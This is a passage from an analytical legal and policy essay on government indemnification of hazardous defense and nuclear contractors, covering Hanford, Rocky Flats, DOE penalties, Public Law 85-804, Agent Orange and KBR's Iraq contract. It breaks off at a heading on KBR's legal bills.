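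The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government contractor defense can cover how a contractor makes a product as well as the product's design, but ruled that the Price-Anderson Act displaces the defense in nuclear cases. The Supreme Court had decided *Boyle* on June 27, 1988, less than two months before Congress amended the Act, so the judges doubted that Congress had written the amendments with the defense in mind. They also thought the defense would defeat one of the Act's main purposes. The government had indemnified the companies so that injured people could collect, but if the companies were immune, the government would have nothing to pay. *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities?* (Addicott, 1997) had made much the same argument a decade earlier.

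The second reason is stronger. The timing of *Boyle* was an accident, but a company with a full indemnity loses no money when a court holds it liable. Immunity would have saved the government the cost of compensation and done little for DuPont and GE except spare them an adverse verdict.

The companies also gave three reasons why they should not be strictly liable, one of which was that the Chicago scientists had set limits on exposure. Other appeals courts had ruled that a nuclear operator is not liable if it stays within federal dose limits. The Ninth Circuit agreed, but held that the wartime limits were only internal rules for one site and did not have the force of law. The ruling therefore helps people harmed before federal limits existed much more than it helps the neighbors of a modern plant.

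The companies next argued that nobody in the 1940s had understood the risks of iodine well enough to call the work abnormally dangerous. The judges replied that the companies should have expected some of the dangers, and cited as evidence the indemnity, which the companies had wanted because the work was risky.

Finally, the companies said they had been performing a public duty. The judges called this a close question but concluded that the exception protects only those whom the law requires to do dangerous work, such as a railroad that must accept explosives as freight. DuPont had been free to refuse, however strongly it felt about the war. The judges added that the government had relied on the companies' expertise, not the reverse. This describes DuPont's position in 1942 fairly well, but GE's less well, because the Atomic Energy Commission had overruled GE on cooling times.

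The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, as Goetz, in *Federal Contractor Liability*, notes.

### What the lawyers and the plaintiffs received

In the lawsuit's early years, the six companies that had run parts of Hanford each had their own lawyers. GAO counted 62 outside attorneys and 44 legal assistants working on the case in one month of 1992, at a cost of more than $455,000. DOE paid the legal bills with little scrutiny. One former contractor approved its main law firm's bills from a two-page monthly summary that omitted the hours worked. GE hired a public relations firm to analyze trends in the case and passed the cost on to DOE.

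Steele and Lynch reported in *Hanford*, part of a newspaper series on spending at the site, that the defense had cost $29.6 million by the fall of 1994. The Energy Secretary called the legal fees "completely unacceptable." DOE limited what it would reimburse and made the companies share a lead contractor and its lawyers, which it expected to cut the annual cost by nearly 60 percent.

Spending on the legal defense fell after 1994. Steele told Democracy Now! in April 2009 that the total had reached about $60 million, which works out to roughly $2 million a year after 1994, compared with about $8 million a year before. The bills DOE released to her the following year, listed in Riclife's *Freedom of Information Act Request (FOI 2010-01591)* (2010), come to about $775,000 for fiscal 2009. A downwinder quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Downwinders' Struggle for Justice* puts the cost of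 the defense at $80 million.

The known payments to plaintiffs are far smaller. Stanton and Wise together won about $545,000, and Steele said in 2009 that no sick person had yet received any money. Law360's *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* reported that DOE agreed in July 2011 to pay nearly $800,000 to settle with 139 plaintiffs, or about $5,750 each. The last large group settled in the fall of 2015 for confidential amounts, which the government was expected to pay.

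Based on publicly available figures, the government spent at least 40 times as much on the defense as on compensation. The true ratio is lower, perhaps much lower, because those figures exclude the final settlements, whose cost is not known outside the case.

### Did the indemnity remove the reason to settle?

Richard Eymann, a lawyer for many of the downwinders, called the companies' approach a "scorched-earth defense," and Steele and Lynch wrote that the companies had no incentive to settle. For example, if a claim has a 10 percent chance of winning $300,000 and would cost $100,000 to defend, a company that pays its own bills expects to lose $130,000 by fighting, so it should accept any settlement below that. A company with a full indemnity loses no money either way, but it may prefer to fight because a settlement can look like an admission that it made people sick.

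A contractor can even profit from being sued. By the early 1990s, NLO, which had once run the Fernald uranium plant, existed only to manage its legal defense, and it earned almost $1 million in fees for doing so over three years. The case eventually settled.

But the indemnity shifts the expected loss of $130,000 to the government, which then has the same reason to settle that the company would have had. DOE could have acted on that reason at Hanford, since it could have taken over the defense and had to approve the amount of any settlement. It generally left the contractors to defend themselves.

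In another Hanford case, Tom Dellinger sued the contractor ICF Kaiser for wrongfully firing him and offered to settle for $750,000. Kaiser refused, and two months later a jury awarded him $794,564. After an appeal, the government paid him $982,922 and Kaiser's lawyers $696,934. Although the government bore the cost of refusing the settlement, DOE's former chief counsel at the site said the decision had been up to Kaiser.

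DOE's wider record is more mixed. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) found that in about five and a half years the department had reimbursed its contractors for $249.4 million in legal costs and only $81.1 million in judgments and settlements. But most of the legal costs came from cases that were still open. In closed cases, DOE paid $52.9 million in legal costs, less than it paid to claimants. Well over half of the closed cases ended in a settlement, so reimbursement does not prevent contractors from settling.

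Many of those were small disputes over injuries or discrimination at work. Lawsuits over radiation and toxic exposure lasted longer, and 24 of the 40 (60 percent) were still open at the end of the period, compared with about 30 percent of all cases. The indemnity covered both kinds of case, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The difficulty of proving what caused a cancer probably explains more of it.

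Officials mostly justified paying for the defense by pointing to the contracts. Robert Nordhaus, DOE's chief lawyer in 1994, thought the spending on the downwinders' case was excessive but said he was bound to indemnify the current contractors. That obligation explains why the government paid the lawyers, but the government could also have honored the contracts by settling.

The better reason for fighting the claims was that many were weak. Only two of the twelve bellwether plaintiffs won any money. The companies had also publicly offered $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for thyroid nodules, but only to people whose doses were high enough.

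It is less clear that fighting the claims saved the government money. The jury's awards average about $45,000 across all twelve bellwether plaintiffs, including those who got nothing. At that rate, 2,000 claims would have cost about $91 million. The estimate is rough, because lawyers picked the twelve and three of the losing plaintiffs had won new trials. Still, the government spent $60 million to $80 million on the defense, not counting the confidential settlements. It could perhaps have paid the downwinders a similar total in the 1990s, when more of them were alive.

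The charge is right about the contractors, who had no financial reason to settle. But DOE had a reason to settle and the authority to do it, and the lawsuit went on for 21 years after DOE's own chief lawyer had criticized the cost. An indemnity works badly when the agency paying for it leaves the decisions to the contractor.

### The limits on the contractors' protection

The government paid, or was expected to pay, whatever the downwinders received. DuPont and GE risked their reputations and perhaps later government work, though the government hired DuPont to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms. Because both companies had agreed to work without profit, the government had no meaningful fee to withhold as punishment.

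Contractors at DOE sites now face somewhat more financial risk. Between 1998 and early 2003, they paid an estimated $12 million of their own litigation costs, or about 3.5 percent of the total. *Appeals Court Rejects Bechtel Request for Legal Fees* (Barber, 2019) reports that a federal court refused in 2019 to make the government reimburse Bechtel for $500,000 spent on discrimination suits at Hanford.

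GAO identified only one case in which a contractor had paid all the costs because of the exclusion for senior managers' misconduct or poor business judgment. Such conduct may be rare, but DOE's inspector general found that the department had reimbursed settlements without the required reviews for misconduct, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Reimbursing Contractors for Questionable Legal Costs* (2016).

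At Hanford in the 1940s, the Army and then the Atomic Energy Commission supervised the contractors while also pressing them for more plutonium. Because of secrecy, no one else could monitor the work, and neighbors could not object to the short fuel-cooling times or keep their children from drinking contaminated milk. By the time they could sue, the largest releases had occurred more than 40 years earlier.

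## Rocky Flats and the use of fines in place of damages

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles from downtown Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from the 1950s until 1989. Dow Chemical ran it for the government until 1975, and then Rockwell International did. The government had agreed to indemnify both companies, as it had the operators of Hanford. But federal prosecutors charged Rockwell with environmental crimes, and the company agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine. The plant's neighbors later won a settlement about 20 times as large, which the government paid.

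Congress had adopted a similar division in 1988 for all of DOE's nuclear contractors. The government would continue to pay for the harm they caused, and DOE could fine them for breaking its safety rules.

### The raid and the grand jury

Workers at Rocky Flats mishandled radioactive waste for years. Neil Gorsuch, then a federal appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, summarized what they did in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation* (Gorsuch, 2015). They poured some of the waste into the ground, and it leached into nearby water. They released some into the air, and it settled into soil throughout the area.

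The contamination began while Dow ran the plant. By the early 1970s researchers had found more plutonium than normal on nearby land. Dow Chemical and Rockwell International pointed out in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, that these findings were widely publicized and that almost all the properties in the neighbors' lawsuit were developed afterward. They also cited a federal health agency's 2005 conclusion that the plutonium in the soil was no apparent danger to public health. The companies were arguing their own side, but the agency's finding is a good reason to doubt that the plant made many of its neighbors ill.

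In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched the plant, and production stopped. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, then spent more than two years on the case. By August 1991 its members wanted to indict Rockwell, five of its managers, three DOE managers, and EG&G, the company that had replaced Rockwell, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The jurors did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months.

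In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors under the federal hazardous waste and clean water laws. Its $18.5 million fine was the second largest ever for illegal pollution. In exchange, the government agreed to a settlement that protected Rockwell and its workers from further federal and state prosecution, according to *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*. Prosecutors never indicted any of the eight managers.

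### The fine and the fees

A House subcommittee investigated the plea agreement and concluded that the Justice Department had settled too quickly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, the subcommittee's report found that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from running the plant between 1987 and 1989, while it was polluting illegally. Rockwell therefore earned about $22.5 million in those years.

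The comparison is slightly unfair to the prosecutors, because Rockwell earned that money for all its work at the plant, not only the illegal part. It also lost any later fees when it stopped running the plant in 1989. But a fine has to exceed the gain from breaking the law to deter a company that might never get caught. A company that saw a 50 percent chance of getting caught would have expected to lose only about $9 million in fines.

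The Justice Department called the subcommittee's report misleading and inaccurate and said its prosecutors had used sound judgment. Politics may have affected the subcommittee's criticism. *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, a law review article, describes two other inquiries by House Democrats into the department's environmental cases, one of which produced a critical report days before the 1992 presidential election. That is a reason to be cautious about the charge that prosecutors did not care about environmental crime, but it does not affect the comparison between the fine and the fees.

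Rockwell probably paid the fine with its own money. After the government joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against the company, Rockwell tried to undo its plea agreement, but a federal appeals court refused to allow it in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*. Rockwell would have had less reason to fight the fine if it could have passed it on to the government.

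The government did pay some of the company's legal fees. Nartker (2014) reported in *DOE Agrees to Pay Boeing $4.5 Million in Rocky Flats Legal Fees* that DOE agreed to the payment after nearly ten years of dispute with Boeing, which had bought Rockwell's defense business in 1996. The government also paid for the site's cleanup. GAO put the cost at about $10 billion in 2005 dollars, including about $630 million in fees for the cleanup contractors.

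### Twenty-six years of *Cook v. Rockwell*

In January 1990 people who owned property near the plant filed a class action against Dow and Rockwell. The class covered 30 square miles east of the plant. The owners claimed trespass, because plutonium particles had entered their land, and nuisance, because the plant had interfered with their use and enjoyment of it. They asked for compensation for the fall in their property values and for punitive damages.

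The case took more than 15 years to reach a jury. The amount the companies owed then changed several times.

| Date | What happened | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The jury found for the owners | $377 million |
| June 2008 | The trial judge added interest going back to 1990 | $926 million |
| September 2010 | An appeals court reversed the judgment | Nothing |
| January 2014 | The trial judge refused to enter a new judgment under state law | Nothing |
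| June 2015 | The appeals court told him to enter one | Possibly more than $1 billion |
| May 2016 | The parties settled | $375 million |

The jury awarded the owners about $177 million for lost property value and $200 million in punitive damages. *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, a case history by the owners' law firm, Berger Montague, gives the verdict as $554 million. That figure counts the property losses twice because the jury awarded the same sum for trespass and for nuisance, though the owners could collect it only once.

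The 1988 ban on punitive damages against indemnified contractors did not prevent this award, probably because most of the conduct predated the ban. Brown notes that another court had refused to apply the ban to claims that arose between 1951 and 1985. In 1996 a senator proposed extending the ban to lawsuits already under way, but his bill never got a hearing.

The American Lawyer (2008) reported that DOE was going to pay the punitive damages for both Dow and Rockwell under their indemnities, and the government confirmed its obligation to Boeing soon after the judgment. Taxpayers would therefore have paid a penalty that the jury had meant for the two companies.

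#### The 2010 reversal

The trial judge had told the jury that the owners did not have to prove any physical damage to their land. They could win on the nuisance claim by showing that the plutonium had exposed them to "some increased risk of health problems." The owners' experts testified that any exposure to plutonium raises the risk of cancer, but they said the added risk was small and they could not quantify it.

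The companies argued on appeal that this was not enough under the Price-Anderson Act, and the appeals court agreed. Murphy (2010), in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, explained that a claim under the Act requires a "nuclear incident," which the Act defines as an event that causes injury, illness, damage to property or loss of its use. Neither contamination alone nor a fall in price qualifies.

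Gorsuch later called this argument a "curious tactical decision." The Act's indemnity applies only to nuclear incidents, so contractors usually want a court to find that one has occurred. Dow and Rockwell had argued that none had occurred, to escape a $926 million judgment they did not expect to pay.

#### The 2015 ruling

The owners then accepted that they could not prove a nuclear incident and asked instead for a judgment under Colorado's ordinary nuisance law. The jury had already found a nuisance, and the appeals court had approved the instructions on that claim. The companies replied that the Act preempts state law, so anyone who claims a nuclear incident and fails to prove it can recover nothing.

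Gorsuch rejected that argument, first because the companies had failed to develop it in their first appeal and it was too late to raise it 25 years into the case. He also found nothing in the Act that takes away state claims in this situation. On the companies' reading, Congress would have guaranteed payment to people with large nuclear claims while leaving those with smaller ones no remedy. He thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted such an odd result.

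His second reason has had limited influence. The companies told the Supreme Court that other appeals courts allow people to recover for radioactive releases only under the Act. In 2021 another appeals court held that the Act does preempt state claims arising from a nuclear incident, and called *Cook* a unique case. Neighbors of a plant elsewhere in the country may therefore be unable to use the same approach.

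#### Who paid

The ruling could have left the companies with a large judgment and no indemnity under the Act. But Dow's spokeswoman said that DOE indemnified the company, so legal costs and judgments would have "no financial impact on Dow," according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado's Rocky Flats Case*. The companies even argued that the Supreme Court should take the case because the government might have to pay more than $1 billion.

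Rockwell and Dow settled in May 2016, shortly before the Supreme Court was due to decide whether to hear the case. Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million, CBS News reported, and both companies expected DOE to repay them in full. In January 2017 the Treasury paid Dow and Boeing the whole $375 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*. A DOE official said that the Price-Anderson Act required the payment. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether the Act's indemnity covers contamination that falls short of a nuclear incident.

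Property owners near Rocky Flats recovered far more than the people who lived downwind of Hanford. The difference probably has more to do with what each group had to prove than with how badly each plant's operators behaved. The property owners had to show that their land had lost value, which an appraiser can estimate for a whole neighborhood at once, while each Hanford plaintiff had to prove that radiation had caused a particular illness.

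### The penalties Congress added in 1988

The Rocky Flats fine came from ordinary pollution laws, while the 1988 penalties apply specifically to contractors with a DOE nuclear indemnity. Congress adopted those penalties instead of making the contractors repay the government after an accident.

In April 1986 a Senate committee approved a fine of up to $10 million for a contractor that caused a nuclear incident through gross negligence or willful misconduct, but Congress adjourned before either house took up the bill. A year later the same committee voted to allow the same fine for any nuclear incident. Contractors wrote to object, and several said they might stop working for DOE. The Energy Secretary threatened to recommend a veto if the penalties were too severe. A month later the committee replaced the provision with a fine of up to $100,000 for each violation of a nuclear safety rule, with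 each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

The full Senate approved the new penalties in March 1988 by 94 votes to 0. On the same day it voted 53 to 41 to set aside a proposal to make contractors repay the government, even though another senator had amended it to cap each contractor's repayment at its award fee, the part of its pay that depends on performance. The penalties could in theory cost a contractor much more than that. A single violation lasting a year could lead to a fine of $36.5 million, though DOE would decide whether to impose one.

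DOE can fine the contractor, its subcontractors and its suppliers. The maximum fine rose to $110,000 in 1997, and since 2015 agencies have had to adjust such penalties for inflation every year. The fines do not apply to individual managers, but a separate criminal provision does. A director, officer or employee of an indemnified company who knowingly and willfully breaks a nuclear safety rule can go to prison for up to two years for a first offense, if the violation caused a nuclear incident or would have caused one if undiscovered.

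#### The exemption for nonprofit operators

Congress exempted seven contractors from the fines, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore. Most were universities or other nonprofits that received no fee beyond their costs, and they argued that a fine would have to come out of their own assets. The seven also included AT&T, which ran the Sandia laboratory. In 1993 DOE extended the exemption to every nonprofit educational institution.

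By 1999 the main reason for the exemption had disappeared. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) found that all but one of the contractors managing DOE facilities could now earn a fee and use it to pay a fine. DOE nevertheless wanted to extend the exemption to all nonprofits. It argued that contract terms were a better way to hold them accountable, although it considered fines appropriate for companies that worked for profit.

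Congress considered limiting a nonprofit's fines to its "discretionary fee." GAO's 2001 testimony, *Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations*, warned that contractors might respond by moving more of their pay into a fixed base fee that DOE could not take. In 2005 Congress removed the exemption and capped a nonprofit's fines at the total fees it receives under the contract in a year, which protects its other assets.

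### How DOE used its power to fine

DOE imposed no fines for eight years. It decided that it first had to turn its safety requirements into formal rules, and began enforcement in 1996. By 1999 it had finished rules in only two of the eleven areas it had planned: radiation protection for workers and quality assurance, meaning how contractors plan and check their work.

The nine rules that DOE had not finished included a proposed rule to protect the public and the environment from radiation. DOE could put such requirements in a contract, but it could not fine a contractor for breaking them. The penalties that Congress had adopted in the same bargain as the indemnity therefore gave little direct protection to the plants' neighbors, who had the strongest interest in the indemnity.

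| Year | Notices of violation | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7 | Largest was $37,500 |
| 1997 | 13 | $1.8 million in total for 1996–98 |
| 1998 | 13 | Largest was $165,000 |
| 1999 | 10 | $1,072,500 in total |

Fines averaged about $55,000 per notice over the first three years. Exempt nonprofits did not have to pay about $605,000, or one-third of the total. The fines then grew quickly. The Department of Energy reported that seven of its ten notices in 1999 carried a penalty, and those seven penalties averaged about $153,000.

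Some of the violations were serious. DOE fined Fluor Daniel Hanford $140,625 for a 1997 explosion at a plutonium facility and for repeatedly failing to follow procedures for preventing an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. Babcock & Wilcox received the $165,000 penalty because it exposed workers at the Mound plant in Ohio to excessive radiation during a filter change and was slow to tell them.

GAO thought the program was useful. DOE published each penalty and the reasons for it, and did not close a case until its staff had checked that the contractor had fixed the problem. But the enforcement office had only four investigators at headquarters, while the worker radiation rule alone covered about 2,000 facilities. The office depended heavily on contractors to report their own violations. DOE's inspector general found in January 1999 that the contractor at Oak Ridge was not identifying and reporting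 some possible violations.

DOE's local offices also disagreed about which buildings the rules covered. The Savannah River site in South Carolina counted its closed reactors as nuclear facilities, which made them subject to the quality assurance rule. Hanford did not, although its closed reactors also contained radioactive material.

### A fine, a fee and the cost of an accident

The University of California's work at Livermore shows how small the fines were. In fiscal 1998, DOE penalized the university for exposing workers to too much radiation and for repeatedly violating procedures for preventing an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The table compares those penalties with the university's fee that year and with the damages it would have avoided paying if it had caused as much harm as the Rocky Flats settlement covered.

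| Item | Amount | Compared with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Average DOE penalty, 1996–98 | $55,000 | 1 percent |
| Livermore penalties, fiscal 1998 | $313,125 | 5 percent |
| Fee the university earned | $6.1 million | |
| Damages on the scale of Rocky Flats | $375 million | 61 times |

The university was exempt, so it did not pay the penalties. It also received 96 percent of its available fee despite the violations. Under the next year's agreement, the most it could lose for poor health and safety performance was $252,000.

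The damages are so much larger than the fee that no contractor could sensibly agree to pay them, which supports the argument for some kind of indemnity. But a fine can change a contractor's behavior without matching the damages. The government usually reimburses the cost of safety measures, so a contractor is most likely to cut corners when safety work threatens a deadline on which its fee depends.

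Suppose a contractor will lose $500,000 of its fee if it stops work for a required two-week safety check, and DOE has a 50 percent chance of finding out if it skips the check. With a typical fine of $55,000, the contractor's expected loss from skipping the check is $27,500, so it has a strong reason to keep working. If DOE instead charged the 1999 maximum of $110,000 for each of the 14 days, the fine would be $1.54 million and the expected loss $770,000, and the contractor would do better to stop work. Congress had given DOE enough power to deter the violation, but DOE's usual fines were too small to do so.

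### Whether fines reach managers better than damages

One advantage of fines over damages is that they can be imposed within a year or two, while the managers responsible are still in their jobs. The final payment for Rocky Flats came 27 years after Rockwell stopped running the plant and 41 years after Dow did. Even without an indemnity, shareholders would have lost money from a judgment that late, but the managers would have learned very little from it.

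DOE can also fine a contractor before anyone gets hurt. A crew that ignores the limits on how much plutonium it may keep in one place might do so many times without an accident, and neighbors have no claim until something goes wrong. Even then they may struggle to prove their losses, as property owners near Rocky Flats did in 2010. An inspector only has to show that the crew broke the rule. Because the contractor pays the fine itself, a $100,000 fine can affect a manager more than a $900 million judgment that the Treasury pays.

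DOE has a conflict of interest because it is also the customer. It needs the contractor to meet its production and research goals, and a serious violation can reflect badly on the DOE officials who were supposed to prevent it. At Rocky Flats, the grand jurors wanted to indict three of those officials. DOE could hardly have investigated that case impartially, and the agents who searched the plant came from other agencies.

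DOE's record as a customer supports this concern. At the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, radioactive tritium leaked from a fuel storage pool into an aquifer that supplied drinking water. DOE had repeatedly rated the contractor's health and safety work as good or excellent, and in 1996 only 7.5 percent of its evaluation criteria concerned that work. DOE eventually ended the contract. The problem also continued at Rocky Flats after Rockwell left. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) examined how DOE had raised the next contractor's rating, which earned that contractor an award fee.

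DOE tried to reduce the conflict by separating its enforcement office from the offices that run its programs and negotiate its contracts, and GAO considered the enforcement office relatively independent as a result. In 1999 the Energy Secretary also ordered that a contractor's entire fee depend on safety, which could matter more than the fines if DOE were willing to withhold it. But under both changes, DOE still decided whether to penalize its own contractors. An outside regulator with the same power to fine could also act quickly and early, and would not have a production schedule to protect.

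Outside regulators also failed at Rocky Flats. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) blamed the EPA and Colorado's health department, as well as DOE, for inadequate oversight. It also concluded that Rockwell had controlled DOE by controlling what the department learned about conditions at the plant. The government paid the neighbors, and Rockwell paid a fine and lost its role running the plant, but only after federal agents had gone in to collect the evidence themselves. A system of fines that relies on contractors to report their own violations is weakest against a company that controls what the government learns.

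## Public Law 85-804 and indemnity by contract clause

The Price-Anderson Act requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its nuclear contractors, but a company that builds missiles or handles explosives for the military usually has to ask for an indemnity, and an official can refuse. The main legal basis for granting one is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the President authorize agencies to sign or change contracts without regard to other contract law when doing so would help the national defense.

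### From the 1958 statute to open-ended promises

The statute applies to much more than accidents, and even lets an agency pay a contractor more than the contract requires without getting anything in return. Martin Marietta and two subcontractors asked for $110.7 million on this basis after the Army canceled an air defense program in 1992. The Army refused, according to the Congressional Record's *Contractual Actions, Calendar Year 1994 to Facilitate National Defense* (1996).

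The main obstacle to indemnities was the Anti-Deficiency Act's ban on promising money that Congress has not appropriated. President Eisenhower's executive order of November 1958 let the Defense Department use its new power only within the amounts appropriated, so an indemnity could still run out when a contractor needed it. President Nixon amended the order in July 1971 to lift this limit for indemnities against any risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear.

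An official can now commit the government to pay for an accident of any size without a vote in Congress, and the purchasing rules do not require a dollar ceiling. But Defense officials told GAO for its 2024 review of these indemnities that they would probably ask Congress for a special appropriation if a claim exceeded their available funds.

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 3861, covers research and development contracts. The military's purchasing rules, in DFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, allow an indemnity for injuries to outsiders and damage to the contractor's property. The indemnity applies only to losses that arise directly from the work and are not covered by insurance.

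### How a contractor gets an indemnity

To request indemnity, the contractor first defines the risk it wants covered, describes its exposure, and lists all its insurance that might apply. The agency's lawyers and program staff review the request, and under Public Law 85-804 the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force usually makes the final decision. The Missile Defense Agency estimated that a request takes three to six months, and the Air Force estimated eight months to a year. The Navy handles its nuclear programs together in one annual memorandum.

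Neither statute defines "unusually hazardous." In 2021 Congress listed explosions, toxic releases and similar dangers from rockets, hypersonic weapons and some classified programs, but only for a report it had requested. Defense officials prefer to decide case by case, since a narrow definition might leave out a risk that deserves cover. That flexibility could in principle extend to AI, but it also causes disputes. Officials from the Defense Logistics Agency, the Navy and the Defense Department's purchasing office could not agree on what unusual hazard a supplier of spare parts for nuclear vessels would face, and the logistics agency came to treat some of the parts as impossible to buy.

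The approving official is supposed to consider whether the contractor could buy insurance instead, and at what price. Few contracting officers know much about insurance. The Defense Contract Management Agency has specialists who can help, but GAO found that the Navy, which received most of the indemnity requests, did not use them. Some Defense Logistics Agency officials had not heard of these specialists.

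The same agency also has safety managers who visit contractors' sites. According to LaPlante (2022), then in charge of the Defense Department's purchasing, they can advise an official to demand more safety measures before granting an indemnity. This is probably the best time to ask, because the contractor wants something that only the government can give.

### Misconduct by principal officials

The standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers three kinds of loss: claims by outsiders and the contractor's own employees, damage to the contractor's property, and damage to government property. The government pays only for losses that result from the risk defined in the contract and that insurance does not cover. The contractor must pay its own insurance deductible, and if it later reduces its coverage, the government's liability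 does not increase. The government can take over the defense of a lawsuit and pay the injured directly. It pays nothing until the head of the agency decides that the amount is just and reasonable.

The clause does not cover the government's own claims against the contractor, or damage to the contractor's property, when they result from willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the contractor's "principal officials." It still covers claims by injured outsiders in those cases. Principal officials are the people who run the company, a whole plant or a separate major operation.

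Suppose the company running the rocket-fuel plant has this indemnity, and its plant manager ordered the crew to fake the safety inspection. Under the ordinary reimbursement clause, the government could refuse to pay, and the townspeople would collect $700 million of their $2 billion. Under the Public Law 85-804 clause, the insurer would owe $200 million and the government would owe the other $1.8 billion. The government could make the company pay for the wrecked plant, but it could not recover the $1.8 billion by taking over the townspeople's claims, because the indemnity covers claims that arise through subrogation.

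This is much better for the town, but it removes most of the company's financial reason to keep its senior managers honest about safety. The standard clause for research contracts instead excludes all losses that result from senior managers' misconduct. The same explosion, with the same manager at fault, could therefore leave the company with no liability to the town or with enough to bankrupt it, depending on which statute the agency used.

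### The Navy's terms for submarine weapons

The Navy tried to change this balance for Tomahawk missiles and a new hypersonic missile, both carried on Virginia-class submarines. It had at first refused to indemnify Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Electric Boat at all. LaPlante explained that the Navy did not consider the missiles' propellants unusually hazardous and thought the companies could buy adequate insurance for the Tomahawk. Other contractors had found commercial coverage for the same or similar hypersonic programs.

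The companies applied again, and by early 2023 the Navy had agreed to indemnify them, with two changes to the standard clause. The misconduct exclusion now applied to every kind of claim, including claims by injured outsiders, and it extended to misconduct by "operating officials," such as the people who sign off on finished work. One contractor would not accept these terms, so the Navy negotiated an arrangement closer to an insurance policy with a deductible. The table shows who would pay the public's uninsured claims after an accident caused by misconduct.

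| Who misbehaved | Standard clause | Navy's changed clause | Deductible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | Government | Government | Government |
| Operating official | Government | Contractor | Contractor pays the first $1 million and anything above $1 billion; Navy pays the rest |
| Principal official | Government | Contractor | Contractor |

For research on the hypersonic missile, the Navy went further and excluded losses that result directly from misconduct by any employee of the contractor or its subcontractors.

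The deductible is too small to matter much. If an operating official's misconduct caused a $600 million accident, the contractor would pay $1 million. In a $3 billion accident it would pay about $2 billion, enough to seriously threaten even a large company. The contractor therefore keeps the risk that is hardest to insure, and injured people depend on its assets to cover the losses most likely to exceed them.

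### Agent Orange and the missing clause

The contracts for Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam, had no indemnity clause. Manufacturers produced it between 1964 and 1968 under fixed-price contracts, to a formula the military prescribed. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued nine manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of that, and Thompson, a smaller company, paid about $3.1 million. The two had also spent more than $9 million in total on their defense.

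Both companies asked the government to reimburse them and lost 6–2 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Because they had no written indemnity, they had to prove that the government had tacitly agreed to one. Their first argument relied on an old rule that when the government supplies specifications, it guarantees that they will work. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that this guarantee means only that a contractor who follows the specifications will be able to do the job, and that it does not cover later lawsuits by other people.

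Thompson had a stronger argument. The government had ordered it to make Agent Orange under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry to defense work, and had threatened it with fines. Thompson also said that the government knew more about the dangers than the company did. Rehnquist accepted these facts for the sake of argument but thought it unlikely that a contracting officer would have made an open-ended promise that the Anti-Deficiency Act forbade. He also reasoned that because Congress had created formal procedures for granting indemnities, the Court should hesitate to infer an informal one. On fairness, he noted that the veterans could not recover from the government either.

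The rule makes sense for a company that can negotiate a written indemnity like the one DuPont enforced in 2004. But Thompson had little power to demand one because it was not free to refuse the contract. Even if it had obtained an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 in 1964, payment would have been limited to appropriated funds, because Nixon did not lift that limit until 1971.

The manufacturers paid the settlement with the veterans, and Hercules and Thompson bore their full share of it. The military paid nothing, although it had controlled the formula and even the labels on the drums.

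### KBR at Qarmat Ali

KBR, an engineering company, asked for an indemnity on March 3, 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The Army wanted KBR to repair Iraq's oil industry under a contract worth up to an estimated $7 billion. The contracting officer wrote that the risks were extraordinarily high and that KBR would have to start work before it could evaluate the sites properly. The Secretary of the Army approved the indemnity 16 days after the request. It covered, among other things, the sudden or gradual release of toxic substances.

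A later Army Secretary wrote that no other company's Army contract for services in a contingency operation had included an indemnity since 2001, according to Mother Jones' *Does KBR Have a Secret Get-out-of-Court-Free Card?* (2010).

One of the sites was the Qarmat Ali water treatment plant near Basra, where sodium dichromate, an anticorrosion powder that can cause cancer, had contaminated the soil. American and British soldiers guarded KBR's staff there. Soldiers who later sued said that KBR's health and safety workers knew about the powder by April or May 2003 but did not tell the Army Corps of Engineers until mid-August, as Houston Press reported.

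#### The soldiers' lawsuits

In 2012 an Oregon jury awarded 12 National Guard soldiers $85.2 million, which the judge reduced to about $81 million. The jury cleared KBR of fraud, but the judge later found that the company had misrepresented how dangerous the powder was, according to Courthouse News Service. In May 2015 an appeals court threw out the judgment because Oregon's courts had no jurisdiction over what KBR did in Iraq (KBR, 2015). The appeals court did not decide whether KBR had harmed anyone.

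In March 2017, another appeals court upheld the dismissal of 166 soldiers' claims. Susman Godfrey, the law firm that defended KBR, pointed in *KBR Wins in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit* to British tests from 2003 that had found the long-term health risk to be extremely low. The firm chose evidence that helped its client, but the tests predate the lawsuits and the British military had no obvious reason to protect KBR. By 2018, when KBR told investors that the matter was resolved, none of the soldiers' awards had survived.

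#### The dispute over the legal bills

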